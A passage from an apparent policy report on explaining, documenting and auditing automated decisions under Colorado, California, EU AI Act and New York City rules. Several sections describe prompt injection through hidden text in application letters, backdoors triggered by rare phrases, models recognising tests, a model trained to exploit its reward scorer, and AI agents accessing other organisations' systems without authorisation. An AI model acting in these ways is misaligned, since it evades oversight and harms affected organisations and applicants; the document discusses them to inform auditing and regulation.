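This last provision revives the idea of the withdrawn federal circular and extends it well beyond credit. But the draft requires less than the Court of Justice suggested. An applicant who reads "credit score and length of employment" learns which facts counted against her, but not whether a better score would have been enough.

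The rules were not yet final when the state held its public hearing on October 26, 2026. The Department had issued a revised draft on October 6, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists January 1, 2027 as the deadline for adopting them. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups wanted more time to comply. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

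One dispute is whether deployers must name each source of data, including data brokers, as the drafts would require. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the Act requires only categories such as "public records", and that tracing every source may be impossible for large companies. But the Act lists "sources" separately from "categories", which suggests that "sources" means something more. Names are also more useful, because an applicant who learns only that an error came from "public records" doesn't know whom to ask for a correction. Crenshaw's objection that a deployer may not know where its vendor's vendor got the data is stronger.

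### Did the score influence the loan officer?

Colorado's duties apply only if the system's output "materially influences" the decision, which means it must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Suppose a loan officer sees a model's high risk score, reads the application and refuses the loan. She says she would have refused it anyway because of the applicant's missed payments. If the score and the missed payments were each enough for a refusal, neither passes the "but for" test, as with the two fires.

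The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two tests for when an automated output counts as influencing a decision. Under the first, it counts unless its effect was trivial, even if other factors mattered more. Under the second, it may not count if independent information played a significantly larger role. Both include a presumption that the output influenced the decision if it concerned the applicant, the officer either saw it before deciding or saw only what it had screened, and the decision was consistent with it. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence.

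According to Crenshaw, the October draft adopts the second standard and keeps the presumption. He objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a careful officer who independently agrees with an accurate model triggers it every time. He is right, but a presumption only decides who has to produce the evidence. The bank, unlike the applicant, has the officer's notes and knows when she opened the score. To avoid the presumption, a bank could have officers record their views before they see the score, which would also make the human review more genuine.

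### Enforcement in Colorado

Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, and the Act gives applicants no new right to sue. Before 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Many inadequate letters will probably go unpunished. An applicant who receives one can do little except complain, though she can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the company cannot use compliance with the new Act as a defence.

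A company can also withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant so. Unlike the GDPR, the Act doesn't require the company to show the secret to a regulator first, so nobody independent checks the claim unless the attorney general investigates.

Litigation adds some uncertainty. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April and that enforcement was suspended. But Colorado has since replaced that law, and the attorney general's rulemaking page still lists January 1, 2027 as the new Act's starting date, so companies would be unwise to count on a delay.

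### California's narrower test

California's final rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

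For California's rules to apply, the system must also replace human decision-making more or less completely. The rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. They would therefore not cover a bank whose loan officer reads the application as well as the score, though in Colorado the bank might still have to write to the applicant.

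Where California's rules apply, they offer more. A business must tell people before it uses an automated system, and they can later ask how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. The business must also let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Exceptions include systems that only assess whether a candidate can do a job, provided the systems work and do not unlawfully discriminate.

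In Zweifel-Keegan's summary, the right to an explanation includes the "parameters" behind the output. In machine learning, "parameters" often means the weights, but a business would do better to tell a consumer which facts about her affected the result, and how.

### What each law asks for

| Law | Who must explain | Which decisions | What the person can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
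| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The company that controls the data, including a credit agency whose score is decisive | Solely automated, with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data; usually human intervention | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear until December 2, 2027 |
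| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender | Refusals and other adverse decisions on credit | Specific principal reasons | In force |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | The deployer | Adverse decisions that a system materially influenced | The decision and the system's role, with principal reasons under the draft rules; correction; human review | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| California's automated decision rules | The larger businesses covered | Significant decisions without human involvement | How the system processed her data, the output and its use; an opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | Starts January 1, 2027 |

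A creditor in Colorado can send one letter as both its federal and state refusal notice if the letter includes the extra information that Colorado requires.

### Which duties require reading the model's internals?

None of these laws gives the applicant a right to know what a hidden unit means, and Colorado's Act states that even the human reviewer does not need the model's weights. A company can describe the system's role from its own workflow and list the data used from its records. To find the principal reasons, or to show how different data would have changed the result, it must run the model many times but does not need to interpret its activations. Such an explanation seems to satisfy even the requirement to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", since the Court's example concerns only inputs and results.

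Colorado's August draft comes closest to requiring interpretability. If a principal reason for a decision was an inference about someone, the deployer has to identify the inference and the data behind it. In the draft's example, an employer rejects a candidate because of her socioeconomic status, which the system inferred from her employment history and location. The deployer can easily identify the inference if the software produces a field labelled "socioeconomic status". But a neural network might compute a score directly from employment history and location without producing such a field, while a probe could read socioeconomic status from its activations.

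It is unclear whether the employer would then have to report an inference, since a probe alone cannot show that the network used the information. The rule is more workable if it covers only inferences that a system outputs or stores under a name, since the employer would otherwise have to present a contested interpretation as fact. Unfortunately, this reading favours companies whose models' inferences are unnamed. A regulator could reduce that advantage by requiring the employer to test whether candidates with the same qualifications but different locations get different scores.

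A different difficulty arises when an employer uses a language model to rank application letters, because the inputs are words rather than named variables and the model's explanation may not reflect how it produced the ranking. The employer can test whether a career break mattered by deleting it from the letter and running the model again, but it has to guess which passages to change, and the ranking may vary between runs of the same letter. If the employer still cannot find a principal reason, it would breach the August draft's disclosure duty, however good the ranking was. It could avoid this by using the language model only to extract facts for a readable scorecard, as long as the candidate can check those facts first.

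## What can regulators require developers to document and open to inspection?

A job candidate can check the facts that software extracted from her own letter, but she can't check whether it misreads other people's letters more often. That takes test results and records from many applications, which only the developer and the employer have. Regulators can require both of them to document this information and hand it over. The EU's AI Act lists in detail what to document, but providers of hiring and credit systems don't have to comply with these requirements until December 2, 2027.

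### What goes in the file

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out the minimum contents in nine points, which appear with the 2026 changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. Some cover routine matters such as hardware and software versions. Most of what bears on explanation is in points 2 and 3:

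| Annex IV item | What a provider can know | What it may be unable to support |
|---|---|---|
| General logic of the system | The type of model, its inputs, and how a score becomes a decision | That the model "judges applicants to be unreliable" |
| Key design choices, with reasons and assumptions | Which options staff considered, and why they chose one | That training produced the behaviour they intended |
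| What the system optimises for, and the "relevance of the different parameters" | The training objective, and the measured effect of changing each input variable | What each weight means |
| Measures that help deployers interpret outputs | Which tool they get, and how it did in tests | That the tool always gives the model's actual reasons |
| Testing, including potentially discriminatory impacts | Data, metrics and results, in reports that someone has dated and signed | How the model behaves on cases unlike those in the tests |
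| Limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes | Accuracy for particular groups, and failures already seen | That no other harmful behaviour exists |

For the postcode network, such a file would give the formula for h, the refusal rates of 20% and 5%, and the board's reasons for using postcode. The court in *CHEZ* wanted evidence of such reasons, which is more credible if someone wrote them down before the dispute began.

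If the phrase about parameters refers to the weights, nobody could state the relevance of each one in a large language model. A provider would do better to report the effects of the input variables, along with the method and reference it used, since the choice of either can change the answer. The "general logic" requirement is easier to satisfy, because the provider of a language model can describe the model's architecture, its training and the instructions it receives. The provider should be wary of adding that certain layers do the reasoning, because Mahale's analyses often gave conflicting results on claims of that kind.

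The duty to report accuracy for particular groups is useful because overall accuracy can hide differences between them. If a model is right about 95% of 900 majority applicants and 85% of 100 minority applicants, its overall accuracy is 94%, even though its error rate is three times as high for the minority. Point 4 also requires the provider to explain why its metrics are appropriate. If 5% of borrowers default, for example, accuracy is a poor metric, because a program that approves everybody is 95% accurate without identifying a single defaulter.

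Annex IV does not separate the two kinds of statement, so a file could mix them in one paragraph. A regulator could easily fix this by having providers label each statement as a record of what people did, a repeatable measurement, or an interpretation of the network's internals.

Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form. The 2026 amendments extended this option to firms with fewer than 750 employees and turnover of up to €150 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A company of that size can sell software that ranks millions of job applications, so the number of people affected would be a better test than company size.

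### Instructions, oversight and logs

Deployers receive instructions for use instead of the whole file. Under Article 13, these must state how accurate the system was in tests and what is likely to make it less accurate. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, so a provider whose system has no such ability could perhaps leave this out. But the system must still be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and a bare score with no guidance would probably not meet that requirement.

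Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it, and that they be aware that people tend to rely on it too much. They do not have to know why it produced a particular score. A loan officer who knows that the model is unreliable for people with short credit histories has a good reason to overrule it, even if she knows nothing about its hidden units.

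Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the Act specifies the minimum contents of the log, including the input data that led to a match. It sets no such minimum for credit or hiring systems. Their logs could therefore show that a system scored application 311 on Tuesday morning without showing what input it received, and nobody could reproduce the score. A regulator who wants to investigate individual decisions should require logs to include the exact input and the model version.

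Providers must keep the documentation for ten years, but they need to keep the logs they control for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer. If a candidate complains eight months after the system assessed her, the logs of her case may already have been deleted, even though the full description of the model is still available.

### Who gets to see the weights?

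Under Article 43, providers of credit and hiring systems check their own quality management, documentation and development process, without an outside assessor. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, assess some biometric systems and AI in some regulated products. The Commission can extend their role if self-assessment works badly.

A notified body first examines the documentation. Where necessary, it gets full access to the training and test data, and it can demand more evidence or run tests itself. Under point 4.5 of Annex VII, it can also obtain the trained model "including its relevant parameters", but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

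This order is sensible for most questions, since showing that a postcode changed a decision takes two runs of the model and no access to its weights. It works badly for problems that tests tend to miss. Suppose a developer has trained a model to behave differently when it sees a rare phrase. The notified body has to show that its tests are insufficient, but they look sufficient because nobody has tried the phrase.

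The national authorities that police the market have similar rights to documentation and data. If these and the available tests are not enough, Article 74 gives them access to the source code. A neural network's source code may be a short program that multiplies and adds, with everything the network learned stored in a separate file of weights. An authority with only the code could not use the network to score applicants. EU market surveillance law also lets authorities obtain samples of a product and reverse-engineer them. That might cover the weights, but it would be simpler if Article 74 explicitly included them.

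An equality body that suspects discrimination can get the documentation through the market authority. If the documentation doesn't show whether discrimination occurred, Article 77 lets the body ask the authority to organise tests of the system. Such tests would probably help the minority applicants in Northside more than any right to see the model's weights.

The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, though not those that banks provide for their financial services. Article 75a lets the office order companies to provide access to these systems and "explanations relating to" them. The Act doesn't define an adequate explanation. A company can describe its design and tests, but if the office demanded to know what inside the system produced a particular answer, the company might have only an interpretation to offer. It would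 have good reason to label that interpretation clearly, because the fine for misleading information is up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### General-purpose models since August 2026

The Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It usually starts by requesting documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

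Detailed rules on these evaluations took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, access may include the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. Access must be appropriate to the aim of the evaluation, but Article 92 does not require the Commission to exhaust every other method first. The EU can therefore demand the weights of a general chatbot more easily than those of a credit model used for mortgage decisions.

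The Commission has begun by requesting information in writing, and confirmed on September 1 that it had sent formal requests to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. According to Euronews, this is the first case to test how far the AI Act reaches.

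Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and at least one of the agents escaped from a test environment. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models a company never releases. If the exclusion is broad, the Commission could inspect a model only after the period when its developer knows least about it.

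### Late rules, later standards

The duties for systems listed in Annex III, such as credit and hiring systems, were due to start on August 2, 2026, but now start on December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products now start on August 2, 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the 2026 amendments more cosmetic than real. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has only given itself more time.

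The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a harmonised standard, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

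A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, but not how accurate a credit model must be or when its operation is "sufficiently transparent". Without standards on those points, two honest providers could write very different files and both believe they had complied.

### From datasheets to the EU's form

Developers had been proposing their own forms of documentation for years. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset come with answers to standard questions about who collected it, how, and for what uses. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that states a model's intended uses, its test results for different groups, and its limits. Anyone with the model and suitable data can check those test results.

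Model cards usually fall short because they leave information out. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 of them from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least consistently. People who write voluntary documents tend to skip the parts that could put users off.

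The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form. The form lists much the same information as Annex XI of the AI Act, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, the computing power used, and key design choices and the reasons for them. The AI Office can demand this information and compare it with the model, but the public has no general right to see it. The form describes how developers built the model, and it can be entirely accurate without explaining any of the model's answers.

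Companies that build on the model get less information, because Annex XII, which lists what they must receive, leaves out the design choices and the reasons for them. An employer that turns a general model into its own hiring system may become the provider of that system, and would then have to describe the system's general logic without knowing much about its main component. Article 25 partly solves this by requiring a written agreement on the information and technical access that the supplier will give, but a small software firm may have little power to negotiate this agreement with a large AI company.

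### System cards and risk reports

Large AI developers publish a longer document with many new models, often called a system card, that reports their tests of what the model can do and how safely it behaves. Some also publish risk reports, which argue that the remaining danger is low. Outsiders can repeat many of the tests on a released model, and their results sometimes alter the conclusions, as happened with Anthropic's statement that the planted-hint test no longer worked.

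Readers cannot repeat a test that needs an unreleased model or private records, and the developer chooses which tests to report. The evaluation group METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from a public risk report, and those examples made the company's monitoring look weaker. An outside reviewer who can see the withheld material is therefore more useful than another chapter of results.

Regulators can also require developers to document who is responsible for risk. The code of practice requires providers of models with systemic risk to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must describe the allocation in their safety frameworks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Because these are facts about the organisation, an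 inspector can check them by interviewing the people named.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation used safety cases long before AI developers did. For the bank's chatbot, the main claim might be that wrong answers about fees will not cause customers serious losses. Three claims could support it: the chatbot looks up fees in the bank's database, it rarely misquotes them in tests, and staff refund anyone it misleads. A reviewer can challenge each claim, for example by asking whether the test questions resemble those that real customers ask.

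*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments a developer could make about an advanced system, including that it is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, and that it can be trusted even though it could do harm. Tests and inspections can support the first two. The third depends much more on what the system would do in situations nobody has tested, where current interpretability tools are weakest. A regulator should therefore be more willing to accept the first two.

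The usual weakness of a safety case is that its writers want to conclude that the system is safe. They look for evidence that supports this conclusion, and may stop when they have enough to complete the case.

### Three seconds to approve a refusal

A language model that acts as an agent, using software tools over many steps, can leave a record of each step. Suppose a bank's agent prepares loan decisions and a loan officer approves them:

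| Time | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | The agent opens application 311 and two attached letters |
| 09:14:05 | The agent queries a credit agency, which returns two missed payments |
| 09:14:09 | The agent recommends refusal |
| 09:14:12 | The loan officer approves the recommendation |

The officer took three seconds to approve, so she almost certainly did not read the application. An auditor can establish this without working out what the agent believed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue among the problems of systems that rely on a person to confirm each step, and a log of approval times makes it easy to detect.

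The log does not show that the missed payments caused the recommendation. One of the letters might have contained hidden text telling the agent to refuse. Such attacks, known as prompt injection, work because language models do not reliably separate instructions from the other text they read. Syed and colleagues cite a test in which these attacks succeeded against an early agent based on GPT-4 about a quarter of the time. The bank should therefore store the contents of everything the agent read, not just the file names, so that an investigator could run the agent again without the letters.

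The credit agency has its own record of the query, which makes that line hard to fake. Other lines depend on the bank, which could delete an embarrassing one. To expose such changes, each entry can include a code computed from the entry before it, and the bank can deposit the latest code with an outsider every day. If the bank later changed an entry, the codes would no longer match the deposited one. This does not help with events the system never recorded, and Syed and colleagues count gaps in audit trails among the main governance failures of agents. Full records also contain a lot of personal data, so the bank needs to strictly limit who can read them.

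### What banks already do

Bank supervisors reviewed models long before the AI Act. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, the US guidance that became the template for such reviews. It asked banks to document their models in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its limits and its main assumptions. It also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get changes made.

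The guidance described three parts of a model's validation: reviewing whether the design is sound, monitoring whether the model still works as conditions change, and comparing its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 4% of a group of borrowers would default and 7% did, the bank has to find out why. Comparing predictions with outcomes works equally well for a scorecard and a neural network. Reviewing the design is much harder for a network, because nobody chose its weights and so there is no reasoning behind them to review.

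The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, addressed this problem in *Managing Explanations* (2025). Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that existing guidelines on model risk rarely mention explainability but assume it in their rules on documentation, validation and review, which would be hard to meet with complex AI models. They suggest that supervisors may need to accept less explainability in return for better performance if banks manage the risks properly. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit complex AI to certain kinds of exposure, or set a minimum below which its results cannot lower the requirement.

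A floor is a good idea because it limits the damage from a wrong model without requiring anyone to understand the model. But it protects the bank's solvency and does nothing for applicants. If defaults in Northside really are high, the postcode network would predict losses well and could pass a bank's validation while refusing the minority four times as often. Under the AI Act, the financial supervisor will usually also be the authority that checks banks' credit systems, so its staff will have to look for failures that harm applicants but may cost the bank nothing.

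### Does anyone read the file?

Critics of documentation say it turns into paperwork. Companies learn which sentences satisfy an inspector and add them to the file without changing the product. The unfilled sections of model cards are mild evidence for this. In a much worse case, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. The safety case missed the dangers that a competent one would probably have caught.

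Self-assessment under the AI Act encourages the same attitude, since the provider of a hiring system both writes the technical documentation and decides whether it is good enough. The problem is worse for neural networks, because a vague sentence about a system's "general logic" sounds technical and is hard to refute.

The Nimrod review recommended making safety cases shorter and concentrating them on real hazards, rather than abolishing them. Documentation can record why developers included postcode in a model and which alternatives they rejected, which no later test of the model will reveal. A false statement in a file can also lead to a fine, whereas a company that wrote nothing down can claim that it never knew about a problem.

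The file's value depends largely on whether anyone checks it, but an authority can check a random sample instead of every statement. Suppose a file contains 200 statements that an inspector could verify, and ten are false. If she picks 20 at random, she has about a two in three chance of finding at least one false statement, and can then examine the rest more closely. This works only for statements specific enough to check, such as "The model refused 20% of minority applicants and 5% of majority applicants in the March test." An inspector should send back vague statements such as "The model assesses each applicant fairly."

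## What can auditors establish by testing a model?

An inspector can check the refusal rates from the March test by running the test again, without interpreting any hidden units. A single test can also prove that a fault exists, as when a bank's chatbot tells a tester that a non-refundable fee is refundable. Proving that a fault is absent is much harder unless the auditor can try every possible input, as she could with the four applicants in the small credit network.

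### 3,000 clean tests

Suppose an auditor asks the chatbot 3,000 questions about fees and it answers all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model's failure rate is 0.1%, the chance that it passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure is about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean result less likely, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For any large number n of clean tests, the limit is roughly 3/n. An auditor who uses this method on many systems will set the limit too low for at most about one in twenty of them.

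| Clean tests | Failure rate is below | Failures this allows in a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A bank might accept a risk of 1,000 wrong chatbot answers a day if its staff refund anyone who is misled. If the chatbot could also move customers' money, one serious failure a day would be too many. The auditor would need more than a billion tests without a serious failure to show that such failures happen less than once a year at the same volume.

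Even a few failures substantially raise the upper limit on the error rate. If the chatbot got three of the 3,000 questions wrong, its observed error rate would be 0.1%, but its true error rate could be as high as 0.26%.

### When the limit is wrong

These limits are valid only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 2% of customers' questions mix two languages, the auditor writes only in English, and the chatbot gets 10% of the mixed questions wrong. The chatbot will give 2,000 such wrong answers per million questions, and none of them will appear in her results. She would do better to draw her questions from the bank's records, if privacy law allows, and to report the results for each group of customers separately.

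The tests must also be independent. If the auditor wrote 100 questions and reworded each one 30 times, and the chatbot treats all versions of a question alike, she has only 100 independent tests, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 3%.

An auditor's test results cover only the version of the model she tested. The provider can change the weights overnight, and a bank that uses the model in a chatbot can change the instructions it sends along with each customer's question.

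The hardest assumption to check is that the model doesn't act differently when it recognises a test. If it recognised half of the 3,000 tests and behaved perfectly in those, only the other 1,500 would count, and the limit would double to 0.2%. If it recognised all of them, the results would set no limit on failures in real use. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers found patterns in its activations related to recognising tests. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This is one of the best uses of interpretability in a pre-release assessment so far, because questions and answers alone would not have shown the difference. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists the possibility that awareness of being tested is more common than the company believes.

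A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

### Searching the records

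An auditor can avoid some of these problems by examining what a model has already done. Anthropic found three of the four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search missed, in which the model also had internet access. The company noticed this set only while assembling material for METR, the nonprofit evaluation group. Anthropic then ran a simple filter over roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

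The formula 3/n assumes that the tester notices every failure, so even 481 million transcripts can't justify a limit calculated from it. An auditor could estimate how many failures a search misses by adding, say, 100 made-up ones to a copy of the records. If the search finds 80 of them, it probably misses about a fifth of the real ones, or more if the real ones are less obvious.

### 30% against 45%

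Discrimination audits usually compare groups instead of counting failures. Suppose a hiring tool selects 30% of women and 45% of men for interview. The impact ratio is

30% / 45% = 0.67.

Guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, and this tool's ratio is below that threshold.

The same ratio can be strong or weak evidence depending on the number of applicants. If the tool selected 6 of 20 women and 9 of 20 men, a tool that treated both groups alike would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. If it selected 60 of 200 women and 90 of 200 men, that would happen about one time in 500. A small employer can fall below the benchmark by chance, so an audit that reports the ratio without the numbers of applicants and selections is hard to interpret.

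The benchmark can also miss a large disparity. The lender with the postcode network approves 80% of minority applicants and 95% of majority applicants. The ratio is 0.84, so the lender would pass, even though it rejects minority applicants four times as often. When most applicants are approved, an auditor should compare rejection rates too.

Even equal selection rates don't show that a tool treats people fairly. A tool could select the best-qualified 30% of men and a random 30% of women, and the ratio of the two rates would be exactly 1. To detect this, the auditor needs data on qualifications or later performance, or pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

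### New York City's hiring-tool law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent audit based on selection rates every year and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, and notes that the audits cover only disparate impact by race and gender. Other laws cover age and disability. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied, although it may have given a rejected candidate useful evidence for a discrimination claim.

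Few employers have published audit results. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found results from only five companies a couple of months after the law took effect. *Null Compliance* reports a larger search, in which student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The missing reports are hard to interpret, because an employer without one may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. Some employers had stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*.

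The city did little to find out which explanation was right. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, and called its enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department's reviews of the bias audits were inadequate. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

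These audits use simple arithmetic. The law's main weakness is that employers decide whether it applies to them. The city could require every large employer to declare whether software scores or ranks its candidates. A false declaration would be much easier to prove than an unreasonable reading of the law.

The audit can also hide a problem at one employer, because the city's rules sometimes let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool. Suppose the tool selects 30 of 100 women and 45 of 100 men at one employer, and 150 of 300 in each group at a larger one. The pooled rates are 45% for women and about 49% for men, a ratio of 0.92, so the report doesn't show that the first employer selects women at only two-thirds the rate of men.

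### Queries, weights and staff

A selection-rate audit requires only the tool's decisions and data about the applicants. Other questions need more access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels, including partial access to a model's internals, which they call grey-box. For the bank's chatbot, the main ones would work like this:

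| Access | What the auditor gets | A question she could investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The chatbot's answers to her questions | How often does it misstate a fee? |
| White-box | Weights and activations, and the ability to train a copy further | Was the correct fee present in the activations when it gave the wrong one? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results and staff | Did the training data include an old list of fees? |

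Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough, partly because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. She has to guess which ones matter, and she tends to miss rare failures, such as those triggered by a single unusual phrase. With the weights, she can compute gradients, which show what changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, and use them to guide her search.

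An auditor with only black-box access also can't tell which part of a system is responsible for its behavior. The chatbot may seem reliable because a separate filter blocks wrong answers about fees. If the bank replaces that filter, the auditor's results no longer apply. A model that refuses dangerous requests may also still have the knowledge to answer them. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of further training almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. An auditor who can train a copy of the model can look for such hidden abilities, which is especially important if the developer plans to publish the weights.

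Their most ambitious claim is that white-box access can provide evidence that a failure won't happen, while queries can only turn up examples. They imagine an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. The logic is sound, since a model can't act on information it doesn't have. But the auditor can only show that the classifiers she tried failed, and the wrong kind of classifier can miss information that is there. A capable language model will also nearly always represent a user's politics if the user has stated them, so the test would seldom rule out pandering.

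*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries give concrete evidence about the actual system, work for any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper therefore treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and examines when auditors need more. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view. Queries and data about applicants are enough to find out whether a lender refuses one group more often or whether postcode changes its decisions, but they are a poor way to look for a fault that somebody has hidden or that almost never appears.

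Developers object that deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work on site. Outsiders in other fields already have access to sensitive information. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to inspect nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts under contract. A company's own researchers may be a greater risk than its auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire those researchers.

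### Four teams look for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) directly tested the value of access. They trained a language model to have the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the software that scores models during training. Four teams that knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

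The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to bring out odd behaviour. The autoencoders led the investigators to concepts they had not thought to ask about, and the training data then helped them confirm their suspicions. An auditor can use even an unreliable tool this way, as long as she treats its output as a lead to follow up.

The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but four teams is a very small sample. If one team was going to fail regardless of its access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the weights. That team also lacked the training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more. This matters to regulators because reading training data requires no interpretability. Anthropic's automated auditor, which had a natural language autoencoder but no training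 data, missed a similar motive in most of its attempts.

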